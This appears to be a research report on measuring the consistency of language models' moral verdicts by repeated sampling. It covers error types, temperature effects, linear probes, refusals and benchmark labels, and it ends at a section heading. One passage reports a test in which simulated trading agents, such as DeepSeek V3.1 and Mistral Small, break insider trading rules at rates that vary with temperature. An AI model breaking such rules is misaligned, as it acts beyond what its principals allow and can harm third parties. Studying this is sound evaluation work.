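# Sorting language models' moral verdicts by repeated sampling: consistently wrong, mostly wrong and flipping answers, and how well probes read each

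## Repeated sampling, moral verdicts and probes

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same prompt many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and recording how often it gives each answer. Researchers who study truthfulness use it to sort errors. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and separated the mistakes a model made every time from those that alternated with the right answer. They then tested how well a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activations, could find the right answer in each case. The same method can be applied to moral questions, where the answer is a verdict such as "wrong" or "acceptable", though what counts as an error is less obvious.

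*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), a study of how models respond to pushback from users, gives the full text of a typical moral question. A narrator describes a man with an open wound and adds, "I decided to pour water on it to remove bacteria." The prompt asks whether this was morally wrong or morally acceptable, and tells the model to think briefly and finish with a one-line verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 answered "acceptable" on all 21 draws. The reference verdict is the one a study counts as correct, usually the majority view of human annotators. If the reference verdict here is "acceptable", a less reliable model might match it on 0, 5 or 15 of 30 draws.

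When a benchmark takes one answer per question, a model with 0 matches out of 30 always fails the question. A model with 5 matches fails five times out of six, and one with 15 fails half the time. The benchmark records only a pass or a fail, so its results don't show which of these cases applies.

Averaging single answers over many questions does not distinguish a model whose verdicts flip from one that is consistently wrong on some questions. Suppose that, across 100 vignettes, model A gives the reference verdict on 60% of draws for each vignette, while model B always gives it for 60 vignettes and never for the other 40. With one draw per vignette, both have an expected score of 60%. If a researcher instead takes the majority of 30 answers per vignette, breaking ties with a coin flip, model A's expected score rises to about 86% and model B's stays at 60%. The majority vote removes most of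 model A's errors because they vary between draws. Model B's 40 errors repeat on every draw, so agreement between draws does not distinguish them from its correct answers.

Thirty draws also cannot rule out a verdict that never appears among them. If a model gives a verdict with probability p, the chance of missing it in n draws is (1 − p)^n. Huang and Zhang calculate that complete agreement across their 21 draws is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a minority verdict that occurs as much as 13% of the time. With 30 draws, the limit is about 10%. A tally of 0 therefore means the verdict is rare or absent, and some items that score 0 would score 1 or 2 on a second run.

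### Sampling, temperature and the greedy answer

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

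p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens, "acceptable" and "wrong", and the score for "acceptable" is higher by 1. The model picks "acceptable" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 92% of the time at 0.4. In 30 draws, that is roughly 22 "acceptable" answers at the higher temperature and 28 at the lower, from the same model with the same scores. As the temperature falls towards 0, the figure rises towards 100%. At 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, and the resulting reply is called the greedy answer.

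The pattern of verdicts therefore depends partly on the sampling temperature. Verdicts that look divided at one temperature can look nearly unanimous at a lower one, so tallies from studies that used different temperatures are not directly comparable. Orgad and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 after finding that lower temperatures generally gave less truthful answers over repeated trials, and they stopped at 30 samples because overall correctness seemed to level off there. Huang and Zhang used each provider's default temperature. Some current models don't let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores any temperature a user sends, so nobody outside the company can match another study's setting or request a greedy answer.

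The greedy answer can differ from the most common sampled answer. When a prompt asks for some thought before the verdict, as the wound vignette does, taking the most likely token at every step commits the reply early to one line of reasoning. Sampled replies follow many lines of reasoning, most of which could end in the opposite verdict. A study that scores only greedy answers can therefore mark the model wrong on an item it gets right in most samples.

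Commercial services return varying answers even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, the order affects the sum. For example, 0.1 plus 10^20 minus 10^20 comes to 0 when the computer adds from left to right, but to 0.1 when the two large numbers cancel first. Rounding differences this small should matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, which may well be the case when a model flips between verdicts.

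### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. That list is the activation at that layer and token. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many questions and save the activation at one chosen layer and one chosen token. They attach a label to each saved activation, for instance 1 if the model's answer was correct and 0 if it was not. Then they fit a linear classifier, which multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

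P(label = 1) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model does not change.

The last step is to test the classifier on questions that were not used to fit it. An activation holds thousands of numbers, so a classifier trained on a few hundred questions can easily find weights that reproduce the labels by chance. Trying every layer and keeping the best one can also produce a good score by chance, which is why Orgad and colleagues choose the layer on a separate validation set.

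Many studies report probe results as AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a probe might give three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can be calculated without a cut-off between "probably right" and "probably wrong", but it requires cases of both kinds. When a model gets a question wrong 30 times out of 30, AUROC can't be calculated for that question on its own because there is no correct answer to pair with the wrong ones.

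How well a probe works depends a good deal on which token it reads. Orgad and colleagues compared probes at the token that carries the answer with probes at other positions. In their example, a reply names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then goes on about the city, so the answer token is "Hartford". For the model Mistral-7b-instruct on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.71 at the last token of the reply, 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the answer token.

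The probe at the end of the question reaches 0.76 before the model has written anything. All 30 samples of a question share the same prompt, and therefore the same activation at that point, so the probe must give them all the same score. It can reach 0.76 only by separating questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. Some of the 0.85 at the answer token probably comes from the same separation. This doesn't help when the model flips between two verdicts, because the probe then has to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

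Moral probes are often trained to predict the human judgment of a scenario rather than whether the model's answer is correct. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) fitted linear probes to the activations of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The labels were human judgments from ETHICS, a large benchmark of everyday moral scenarios, and did not depend on the model's answers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached 95% accuracy on questions about virtues and 84% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant. Such a probe can be right about a scenario that the model gets wrong on every draw, so it can be tested on these items, where a probe for correctness has no correct answers to compare with the wrong ones.

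However, high accuracy on such a test is not yet evidence that probes detect moral content. In follow-up checks, Xu and colleagues found that their probes relied partly on surface features of the benchmark's templates. Probes trained on commonsense scenarios also fell to near-chance accuracy on questions of justice, though their confidence stayed high.

### The moral questions

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples. Its commonsense morality section is the most relevant here and has about 10,000 vignettes of one or two sentences, including the one about the wound. Crowdworkers wrote these scenarios in pairs, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. Five other workers then relabelled each scenario, and it was kept only if at least four agreed.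 The benchmark deliberately excludes ambiguous dilemmas, so when a model's 30 answers to an ETHICS vignette split 15 to 15, people usually agree on the verdict.

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents MoralChoice, a set of scenarios that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, as decided by a majority vote of three annotators. For example, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run the pedestrian over. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, neither action is clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. These scenarios have no reference verdict, so a model's answers to them can be unanimous or divided but not wrong in the sense used for ETHICS.

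Scherrer and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1 from six versions of each question, using different templates and both orders of the two actions. This yields 30 answers per low-ambiguity scenario and 60 per high-ambiguity one. Answers can split because of the wording as well as randomness, so the method differs slightly from repeatedly sampling one prompt.

The third source is the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict from their own lives and commenters give one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is not enough information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 and gave them to four models. In one, the poster had questioned whether their girlfriend should have a cup of Earl Grey, because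 caffeine regularly gives her severe anxiety. The researchers drew 15 answers per model for each of 200 randomly chosen posts, at a temperature of 0.4, which will produce more agreement than a temperature of 1.

ETHICS also takes some 11,000 longer scenarios from this forum, but Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement among voters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva applied no such filter, so their posts include the contested cases that ETHICS removes, on which one would expect a model's verdicts to flip.

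The first question is which patterns models show on moral questions: how often every draw gives the same verdict, how often that steady verdict contradicts the annotators, and how often the verdict changes between draws. The second is whether probes are more accurate on some of these patterns than on others. No published study appears to have measured this directly for moral verdicts. The evidence has to come from factual questions, where Orgad and colleagues sorted their results by pattern, and from studies of moral probes that did not sort theirs.

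## The error types and how they apply to a two-way verdict

For each trivia question, Orgad and colleagues count how many different answers the model gives in the 30 samples, how often it gives the correct answer, and how often it gives its most common wrong answer. They use these counts and the number of refusals to place the question in one or more of five types.

| Type | Rule, out of 30 samples | Subtypes |
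|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | The model says that it cannot answer in at least 15 | None |
| Consistently correct | The correct answer appears at least 15 times | Always correct; mostly correct with occasional errors |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer appears at least 15 times | Correct answer never appears; correct answer appears at least once |
| Two competing | The correct answer and a wrong one each appear at least 5 times, and their counts differ by 5 or less | None |
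| Many answers | More than 10 different answers appear | Correct answer never appears; correct answer appears at least once |

"Consistently correct" belongs in a taxonomy of errors because a model that answers correctly 25 times out of 30 is still wrong five times.

The other types are easiest to see in the tallies for Mistral-7b-instruct. When the researchers asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. This is the subtype of "consistently incorrect" in which the correct answer appears. When they asked which letter is missing from the names of all 50 American states, the model answered Q, the correct answer, 15 times and X 15 times. When they asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave 22 different names. The most frequent name appeared only four times, and Frederick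 Forsyth, the correct answer, appeared once.

The five types cover 96% of this model's errors on the trivia benchmark, but the rules leave a few gaps. For example, a question with 4 correct answers, 14 identical wrong ones and 12 answers spread over six other names belongs to no type, because no answer appears 15 times, the correct one appears fewer than 5 times, and there are only eight different answers.

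The types can also overlap, as Orgad and colleagues intended. If one wrong answer appears 15 times and the other 15 samples contain more than 10 other distinct answers, the question is both "consistently incorrect" and "many answers". This causes no trouble in their experiments because they train a separate probe to distinguish each type from all the others. But it complicates reporting what share of a model's errors belongs to each type, since the shares can add up to more than 100%.

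### Two verdicts instead of many answers

Consider a moral question with only two possible verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", and assume for now that the model always gives one of them. Let c be the number of samples that match the reference verdict. The opposing verdict then appears 30 − c times, so c determines the whole tally and the other two counts add no information.

A trivia question can have many different wrong answers. Asked 30 times which property on a British Monopoly board lies south of the Thames, Mistral-7b-instruct gave the correct answer, Old Kent Road, 3 times, Coventry Street 17 times, and other answers 10 times. With only two possible verdicts, a model that is correct in 3 of 30 samples must give the same wrong verdict in the other 27.

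Under the original rules, "many answers" is then impossible, because there are never more than two. "Consistently correct" requires c to be at least 15, and "consistently incorrect" requires 30 − c to be at least 15, so c is at most 15. Every tally meets at least one of these two conditions, so the gaps that existed for trivia disappear.

"Two competing" requires the two counts to differ by no more than 5:

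|c − (30 − c)| = |2c − 30| ≤ 5

This holds for c = 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17. These counts also meet the other condition, that each answer appears at least 5 times. So every "two competing" case is also "consistently correct" or "consistently incorrect", and a tally of 15 to 15 is all three. For trivia, the overlap is not automatic. In one of the arithmetic problems that Orgad and colleagues list as "two competing", the correct answer and a wrong one each appear 5 times, far below half of the 30 samples.

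Five non-overlapping parts cover the range from 0 to 30, so no vignette can be called both consistently wrong and evenly divided. The rest of this report uses the names as defined in the table below.

| Type | Samples that match the reference verdict (c) | Place in the original taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently wrong | 0 | Consistently incorrect, correct answer never appears |
| Mostly wrong | 1–12 | Consistently incorrect, correct answer appears at least once |
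| Flipping | 13–17 | Two competing, and also consistently correct, consistently incorrect or both |
| Mostly right | 18–29 | Consistently correct, with occasional errors |
| Always right | 30 | Always correct |

The change of names matters for cases like Caerleon. Orgad and colleagues call 29 wrong answers and 1 right one "consistently incorrect". In the table, the same split between two verdicts is mostly wrong, and only a tally of 0 is consistently wrong. The difference between 0 and 1 matters when a researcher uses a probe to pick the best of the 30 answers, as they did, because the probe can only succeed if at least one of them is correct.

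"Mostly wrong" is a wide category that includes both a vignette on which the model gives the reference verdict 3% of the time and one on which it does so 40% of the time. A majority vote over 30 samples gets both wrong, but the second is much closer to flipping, so it helps to have the tally as well as the type.

Nor is there anything natural about the cut-offs at 13 and 17, which simply follow from the trivia rule. Huang and Zhang use a continuous measure instead. If p is the share of draws that give one of the two verdicts, their measure is

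u = 1 − |2p − 1|

The measure u is 0 when every draw agrees and 1 when the draws split evenly. The paper groups together items with u of at least 0.35, which means that at least 4 of their 21 draws went to the less common verdict. On 30 samples, the same cut-off would include every tally from 6 to 24, a wider band than 13 to 17. A vignette with 8 matches out of 30 would therefore be mostly wrong in the table above but close to the model's boundary by the paper's cut-off. The measure can be used where no reference verdict exists, but it gives consistently wrong and always right vignettes the same score of 0.

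One dataset in the original study, Winobias, is already close to a two-way verdict. It tests gender bias with sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to say which person "she" refers to. In Orgad and colleagues' results for Winobias, the "many answers" row is empty for all four models, as expected with only two candidates, and so is the row for refusals. The rows for consistently correct, consistently incorrect and two competing answers all have entries.

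### Five-way verdicts and free-text advice

Some studies of moral judgment allow more than two verdicts, such as the five in the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. "Many answers" is still impossible with five verdicts, because it requires 11 different answers. But the number of matches no longer determines the rest of the tally, so a researcher also has to record the most common wrong verdict, as for trivia. The researcher also needs a rule for tallies that fit none of the original types, such as 4 matches and 12, 8 and 6 samples for three other verdicts.

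Merging the verdicts into two groups is simpler, but it can change an item's type. Suppose the reference verdict is that the other party is at fault, and 30 samples blame the other party 10 times, no one 9 times and the poster 11 times. With separate verdicts, the correct one has 10 samples and its nearest rival has 11, so they compete. With verdicts grouped by whether the poster did wrong, 19 samples clear the poster and 11 do not, so the item is mostly right.

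How much merging matters seems to depend on the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the same grouping when they edited the posts and looked at which verdicts changed. For GPT-4.1, 72% of the changed verdicts stayed on the same side, with the poster still blamed or still cleared, compared with only 22% for Qwen 2.5. These changes followed edits rather than repeated draws, but they suggest that merging would make GPT-4.1 look much steadier and Qwen 2.5 only slightly steadier.

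For five-way verdicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva measure the spread with normalized entropy:

NE = −(1 / log K) Σ p_k log p_k

K is the number of possible verdicts and p_k is the share of samples that give verdict k. The result is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when they are spread evenly over all K verdicts. A model that flips evenly between two verdicts scores 1 if only two are possible, but log 2 / log 5, or 0.43, if five are.

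Free-text advice requires another step, which is to turn each reply into a verdict that can be counted. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a second language model do this. To check how well-defined the task was, two people labelled 100 replies, with ambiguous ones deliberately over-represented. They agreed on 66% of the five-way labels and on 89% when they only had to say whether the reply blamed the poster. They often disagreed about whether a reply blamed the poster alone or everyone, and about whether it cleared everyone or asked for more information.

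Labelling mistakes affect the "consistently wrong" category most, because a single mislabelled reply can take a question out of it. If the labeller reverses 5% of two-way verdicts at random, a model that gives the same wrong verdict in all 30 replies will have at least one reply falsely labelled as a match 79% of the time. With 1% of labels reversed, this still happens 26% of the time. Anyone sorting free-text advice should probably read lone matches by hand before deciding that a model sometimes gets the question right.

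### How much 30 samples can establish

For any given prompt and settings, a model has some probability p of giving the reference verdict, and the tally is only an estimate of it. If the draws are independent, the chance of exactly c matches is

P(c) = C(30, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(30 − c)

where C(30, c) is the number of ways to choose which c of the 30 samples match.

With 30 samples, the border between consistently wrong and mostly wrong is imprecise. If a model gives the reference verdict with probability 0.05, that verdict is missing from all 30 samples 21% of the time, since 0.95^30 is 0.21. If the probability is 0.02, it is missing 55% of the time. A model with that 0.02 probability on each of 100 vignettes would be classed as consistently wrong on about 55 and mostly wrong on about 45, even though it behaves identically on all of them. A 95% chance of seeing the verdict at least once requires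 59 samples if its probability is 0.05 and 149 if it is 0.02.

This problem seems limited for trivia, where Orgad and colleagues stopped at 30 samples because the share of questions with at least one correct answer had levelled off. If the model had a 1% or 2% chance of answering correctly on many questions, that share should have kept rising. Moral verdicts would need their own curve, as there's no particular reason to expect rare verdicts to be as scarce as rare correct answers are in trivia.

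Flipping is even harder to identify reliably. If a model is equally likely to give either verdict on an item, the item falls in the flipping range, 13 to 17 correct answers out of 30, only 64% of the time. Otherwise it is classified as mostly wrong or mostly right, with an 18% chance of each. Two separate runs of 30 would give such an item the same type only 47% of the time. If the true probability of a correct answer is 0.4, the item is classified as mostly wrong in 58% of runs, flipping in 40% and mostly right in 2%.

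These errors partly cancel out when counting types over many vignettes. Misclassification can only move truly even items out of the flipping category, but it often moves items with a probability of 0.4 or 0.6 into it. The number of flipping items may therefore be about right even when many of the individual labels are wrong. A study that compares probe accuracy between types would then underestimate any real difference, because each group contains items that belong in a neighbouring one.

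The meaning of each type also depends on the sample size. The second column of the next table gives the one-sided 95% limit on the probability of a minority verdict that never appeared in the sample, calculated as before. The other columns extend the rule for flipping to other sample sizes. With 30 draws, the rule allows the two verdict counts to differ by at most 5, so the table allows a difference of up to one sixth of the draws at each size.

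| Draws | Minority probability compatible with unanimity | Matches that count as flipping | Chance that a fair coin counts as flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | None | 0% |
| 15 | 18% | 7–8 | 39% |
| 21 | 13% | 9–12 | 62% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 13–17 | 64% |
| 100 | 3% | 42–58 | 91% |

With three draws, the closest possible split is 2 to 1, which is too uneven to count as flipping. A model that is equally likely to give either verdict will give the same one all three times in a quarter of cases, and a study with three draws would then record it as always right or consistently wrong.

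Several moral studies use three draws, usually to check for noise. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares ten model configurations on 100 scenarios, and treats its three samples as a check on individual calls rather than a study of sampling. The two-way verdict varied between the samples on 0 to 7 of the scenarios, depending on the configuration. Some configurations ran at temperature 0, where one would expect little variation. Three draws also often miss a rare verdict, since one that occurs 10% of the time produces a disagreement in only 27% of triples. The result is therefore good evidence that few scenarios split evenly, but weak evidence about how many have an occasional minority verdict.

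Fifteen unanimous draws are clearly better, but the model could still give the minority verdict as often as nearly one time in five. With 100 unanimous draws, that limit falls to 3%.

### The same question under other settings

The tally depends on the model, prompt, temperature and sample size as well as the question, so an error type applies only to a particular combination of these. The claim "Model X is consistently wrong about vignette Y" is incomplete without the prompt, temperature and sample size.

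Temperature can have a large effect. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran seven models through a published test in which a simulated trading agent can break insider trading rules. They raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and drew 300 samples at each step. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of samples at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. If obeying the rules is the reference verdict, 30 samples would contain about 28 matches at 0 and 14 at 0.6, so the type changes from mostly right to flipping.

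Other models in the test kept the same type at every temperature. Mistral Small was mostly wrong. It broke the rules 59% to 76% of the time, so about 7 to 12 answers out of 30 would match them. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B essentially never broke the rules. Libert and colleagues point out that these three may have learned to recognize a well-known test, in which case they might not be as steady on other dilemmas.

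They also repeated runs of 300 samples six times at a fixed temperature, and the rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. Lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. If the 3 to 10 points are the gap between the highest and lowest run, chance could explain most of it, since six runs of 300 with a true rate of 50% would typically span about 7 points. The change of up to 48 points between temperatures is far too large to be due to chance.

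*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that moral answers rapidly became less steady as the temperature rose. For some OpenAI models, the study calculated the spread of answers directly from the model's scores for the next token, and 50 samples at each of three temperatures agreed well with the calculation. When the verdict is a single token and the provider reveals the scores, this method removes the sampling error discussed above. It does not work when the model reasons before it answers, because the scores for the verdict then depend on the reasoning.

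Temperature and sample size can also act together to change how an error is classified. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error on a factual question as "self-consistent" if the greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all give the same wrong answer. A model that settles its verdict with one token and gives the reference verdict 5% of the time at a temperature of 1 would give it about 0.3% of the time at 0.5. The chance of never seeing the reference verdict would be 96% in 15 samples at 0.5, against 21% in 30 samples at 1. The model would nearly always be classified as consistently wrong under the first procedure, but usually as mostly wrong under the second.

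The wording of the prompt can matter more than the temperature. In their main experiment, Libert and colleagues had nine models play an agent that must decide whether to take one action. In one of the three scenarios, a customer of a financial service asks about its data policy, and the agent has instructions to send a link rather than answer. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same morally relevant facts and drew 100 samples per version at a temperature of 0.7.

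For eight of the nine models, how often they took the action differed by more than 50 percentage points between versions of at least one scenario. The largest difference was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always took the action with one wording and almost never with another. Both choices were meant to be defensible, so there was no reference verdict. With a reference verdict, the model would have been consistently wrong, or close to it, on one version and always or almost always right on the other.

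A model whose verdict depends on the wording answers each wording consistently, but it looks the same as a flipping model once a researcher pools samples across wordings. Scherrer and colleagues combined answers to six forms of each question. If a model were always right on three forms and always wrong on the other three, the pooled tally for a low-ambiguity scenario would be 15 to 15, even though repeated sampling of any one form would show no variation. Repeating a prompt can help a user detect a flipping verdict, but not one that depends on the wording. The types in the table above therefore apply to one exact prompt.

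The instructions around a dilemma can also change the verdict. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left the text of the posts alone but asked models to explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of after, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate part of the prompt that normally sets a model's general behaviour, changed 22.5%. Only about 8% of verdicts differed when the researchers repeated the original prompt, so chance explains only some of these changes.

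Finally, some models answer more consistently than others under the same conditions. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) presented each moral dilemma 100 times to each of four models at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 100 runs on 92 of 144 items (64%), while Mistral Large did so on 47 (33%). Consistency also varied with the kind of dilemma. Across the four models, answers were unanimous on 70% of the items about saving many or few people, compared with 40% of those about the young and the old.

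### Refusals

Models sometimes decline to give a verdict, and how the researcher counts these refusals can determine the type of answer. For example, a model might give the reference verdict in 8 of 30 samples, give the opposing verdict in 4 and refuse in 18. It is mostly wrong if refusals count as errors (8 matches in 30) but mostly right if the researcher drops them (8 in 12). Under the original taxonomy, it counts as refusing to answer.

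The last of these seems the best description, because declining to judge is different from judging wrongly. Two models can both have 8 matches when one gives the opposite verdict in the other 22 samples and the other mostly refuses. It therefore makes sense to count refusals as a separate outcome. If a model refuses in at least 15 of 30 samples, the item's type is refusal. Otherwise, the type comes from the remaining verdicts, with the number of refusals stated next to it. Fewer verdicts also mean less certainty. If a model refuses 14 times and gives the wrong verdict in the other 16 samples, the reference verdict could still have a probability of up to 17% among the replies that contain a verdict.

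Studies differ in how they handle refusals and other invalid replies. Huang and Zhang leave invalid replies out of the total. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) flags refusals and keeps them in the data but never scores them. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which uses trolley-type dilemmas, groups refusals with replies that fail to choose an option and treats both as invalid. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) makes repeated attempts when a model gives no valid decision. Retrying yields more complete data, but unless the study also reports the number of attempts, a model that refuses four times and then gives a verdict would look the same as one that answers at once.

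The researchers who made repeated attempts noticed that many apparent refusals were formatting errors. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports refusal flags on 4.3% of its main trials, mostly for two veterinary dilemmas. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was an exception. Of its 121 flagged replies, 118 responded to the dilemma but declined to put a moral question on a numerical scale, often in cases of assisted suicide. A researcher who wants to know whether a model avoids moral judgment would have to read the flagged replies, because the flag alone doesn't show this.

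Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared direct questions with versions that recast them as puzzles. On one set of yes/no questions, Gemma-2-9B gave no usable answer 99.2% of the time when asked directly and 3.4% of the time in the easy puzzle version. For most of the newer models in the study, the rate was near 0 in both versions. In the trolley study, Llama 2, an older model, chose an option in 93% of replies with the basic prompt but in only 11% when the prompt gave it a male persona.

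Models give no verdict more often when the prompt doesn't demand one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got no verdict in 0.2% of replies when they asked for an explanation followed by a verdict, in 2.0% when the instructions were in the system message, and in 21% when they gave the models only the post. Many of these replies offered sympathy and practical advice. Giving only the post is closer to how people use chatbots, so a forced choice between two verdicts probably shows how a model judges when it has to, but is weaker evidence of how often it would volunteer a judgment.

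In one setting, declining should count as a verdict. Libert and colleagues tested agents that could intervene in a chemical spill or wait for a human. Because waiting has consequences of its own, they treated inaction as one of the two outcomes, and counted a model that always waits as no less decisive than one that always intervenes.

For ordinary questions, a worst-case check shows whether missing replies could have changed the type. Huang and Zhang check their main results this way, assigning all invalid replies to one side and seeing whether the effect keeps the same direction. The same check works for a single vignette. With 20 matches, 8 opposing verdicts and 2 refusals, assigning both refusals to one side or the other gives 20 or 22 matches, and the item is mostly right either way. With no matches, 29 opposing verdicts and 1 refusal, the count could be 0 or 1, so a single missing reply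 leaves open whether the model is consistently wrong.

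## What counts as a wrong moral verdict

Suppose a model judges one vignette 30 times and answers "acceptable" 27 times and "wrong" 3 times. The item is mostly right if the reference verdict is "acceptable" and mostly wrong if the reference verdict is "wrong".

Replacing the reference with the opposite verdict turns c matches into 30 − c. Mostly right items become mostly wrong, and always right items become consistently wrong. Flipping items remain flipping, because their range of 13 to 17 matches is symmetrical around 15. A researcher can therefore recognise a flipping item without knowing the correct verdict, but needs a reference to identify any other type.

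*Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, found that 52 of 69 papers on the moral competence of language models compared the models' verdicts with some reference standard.

Two cases help compare the possible references. The clear case is "I broke into a building", labeled "wrong" in ETHICS. The dilemma is the MoralChoice scenario in which a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die, and the question is whether helping her would be wrong.

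### Annotator consensus

The usual reference is the majority verdict of a small group of annotators. This works well for the break-in. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a firefighter might have a good reason to break in, but their labels are for ordinary circumstances, in which nearly everyone gives the same answer.

Neither benchmark has a label for the case of the dying mother. If 55% of the population thinks that helping her is acceptable, and a researcher labels the case by the majority vote of three randomly chosen people, the label will be "wrong" 43% of the time.

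On clearer questions, people who did not label the scenarios tend to agree with the annotators. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral verdict with a model's reasoning for it. The scenarios came from MORALISE, a benchmark of images paired with short texts, each pair labelled acceptable or unacceptable. When the reasoning contained no planted errors, average agreement with the verdict on a 1 to 7 scale was 5.9 if the verdict matched the label and 2.5 if it did not. Park and colleagues still call a verdict correct only relative to the benchmark, because the labels reflect a consensus of annotators rather than absolute moral truth.

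The main objection is that a consensus reflects the views of a particular group. The ETHICS labels come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Annotators in India matched 93.9% of the labels in the commonsense test set, and the other 6% of answers probably come from some carelessness as well as cultural differences.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new labels for 500 ETHICS items. Three people labelled each item, from a pool of five who shared a broadly Central European background. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% of the final labels. There were three annotators per item and two possible labels, so one annotator dissented on about 18% of the items. The paper uses the majority label as a "pragmatic comparison point", not as moral ground truth.

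In one of these items, someone claims to deserve good publicity from a customer for selling him a nice truck. All three annotators found the claim reasonable, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 did not. If the models gave the same verdict on every draw, the item would count as consistently wrong for all three. But the disagreement seems to be about how much a satisfied customer owes a seller, and the annotators' answer isn't obviously better.

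Other labels may be mistakes. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random prompts from each of three sections of the benchmark. In the utilitarianism section, where the task is to say which of two situations is more pleasant, they disagreed with 19% of the labels and found that 17% of the prompts needed more context. They did not check the commonsense section, which may have better labels.

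Even a few mistaken labels can make up a large part of the consistently wrong category. Suppose that 20 labels in a set of 1,000 vignettes are mistaken. A model that always gives the right verdict will be scored as consistently wrong on exactly those 20. If a slightly worse model also gives the wrong verdict on every draw for 30 correctly labelled vignettes, 40% of its 50 consistent errors are errors in the benchmark. Anyone who studies consistently wrong verdicts should probably check the labels before looking for an explanation in the model.

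### A community vote

A forum such as r/AmItheAsshole has many more judges, and they respond to real conflicts described at length. A vote would presumably match the annotators' verdict on the break-in, and it would produce a winner on the dying mother even if the count were 52 to 48. If the population were divided 55 to 45 and 1,000 randomly chosen people voted, the majority view would almost always win, so the problem with three annotators largely disappears.

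Forum voters are not a random sample. They choose which posts to answer and can read one another's comments. Grouping verdicts can also change which one is most common, both among voters and among a model's answers. If 40 of 100 commenters blame the poster, 35 blame the other party and 25 blame no one, the most common verdict is that the poster is at fault, but 60 commenters clear the poster. A model that clears the poster on all 30 draws is therefore consistently wrong if the three verdicts are counted separately, and always right if the last two are grouped.

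Snoswell and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to choose between such methods, and that a group's combined judgments may contradict one another. For example, suppose three people consider whether a woman wronged a friend by breaking a promise. They agree that she did if she made the promise and it was still binding, and that otherwise she did not. The first person believes that both conditions hold. The second believes that she made the promise but that it no longer bound her. The third believes that such a promise would bind her but that she never made it. Two of the three think that she promised, and two think that the promise was binding, yet two conclude that she did nothing wrong. A model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

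### The full distribution of human answers

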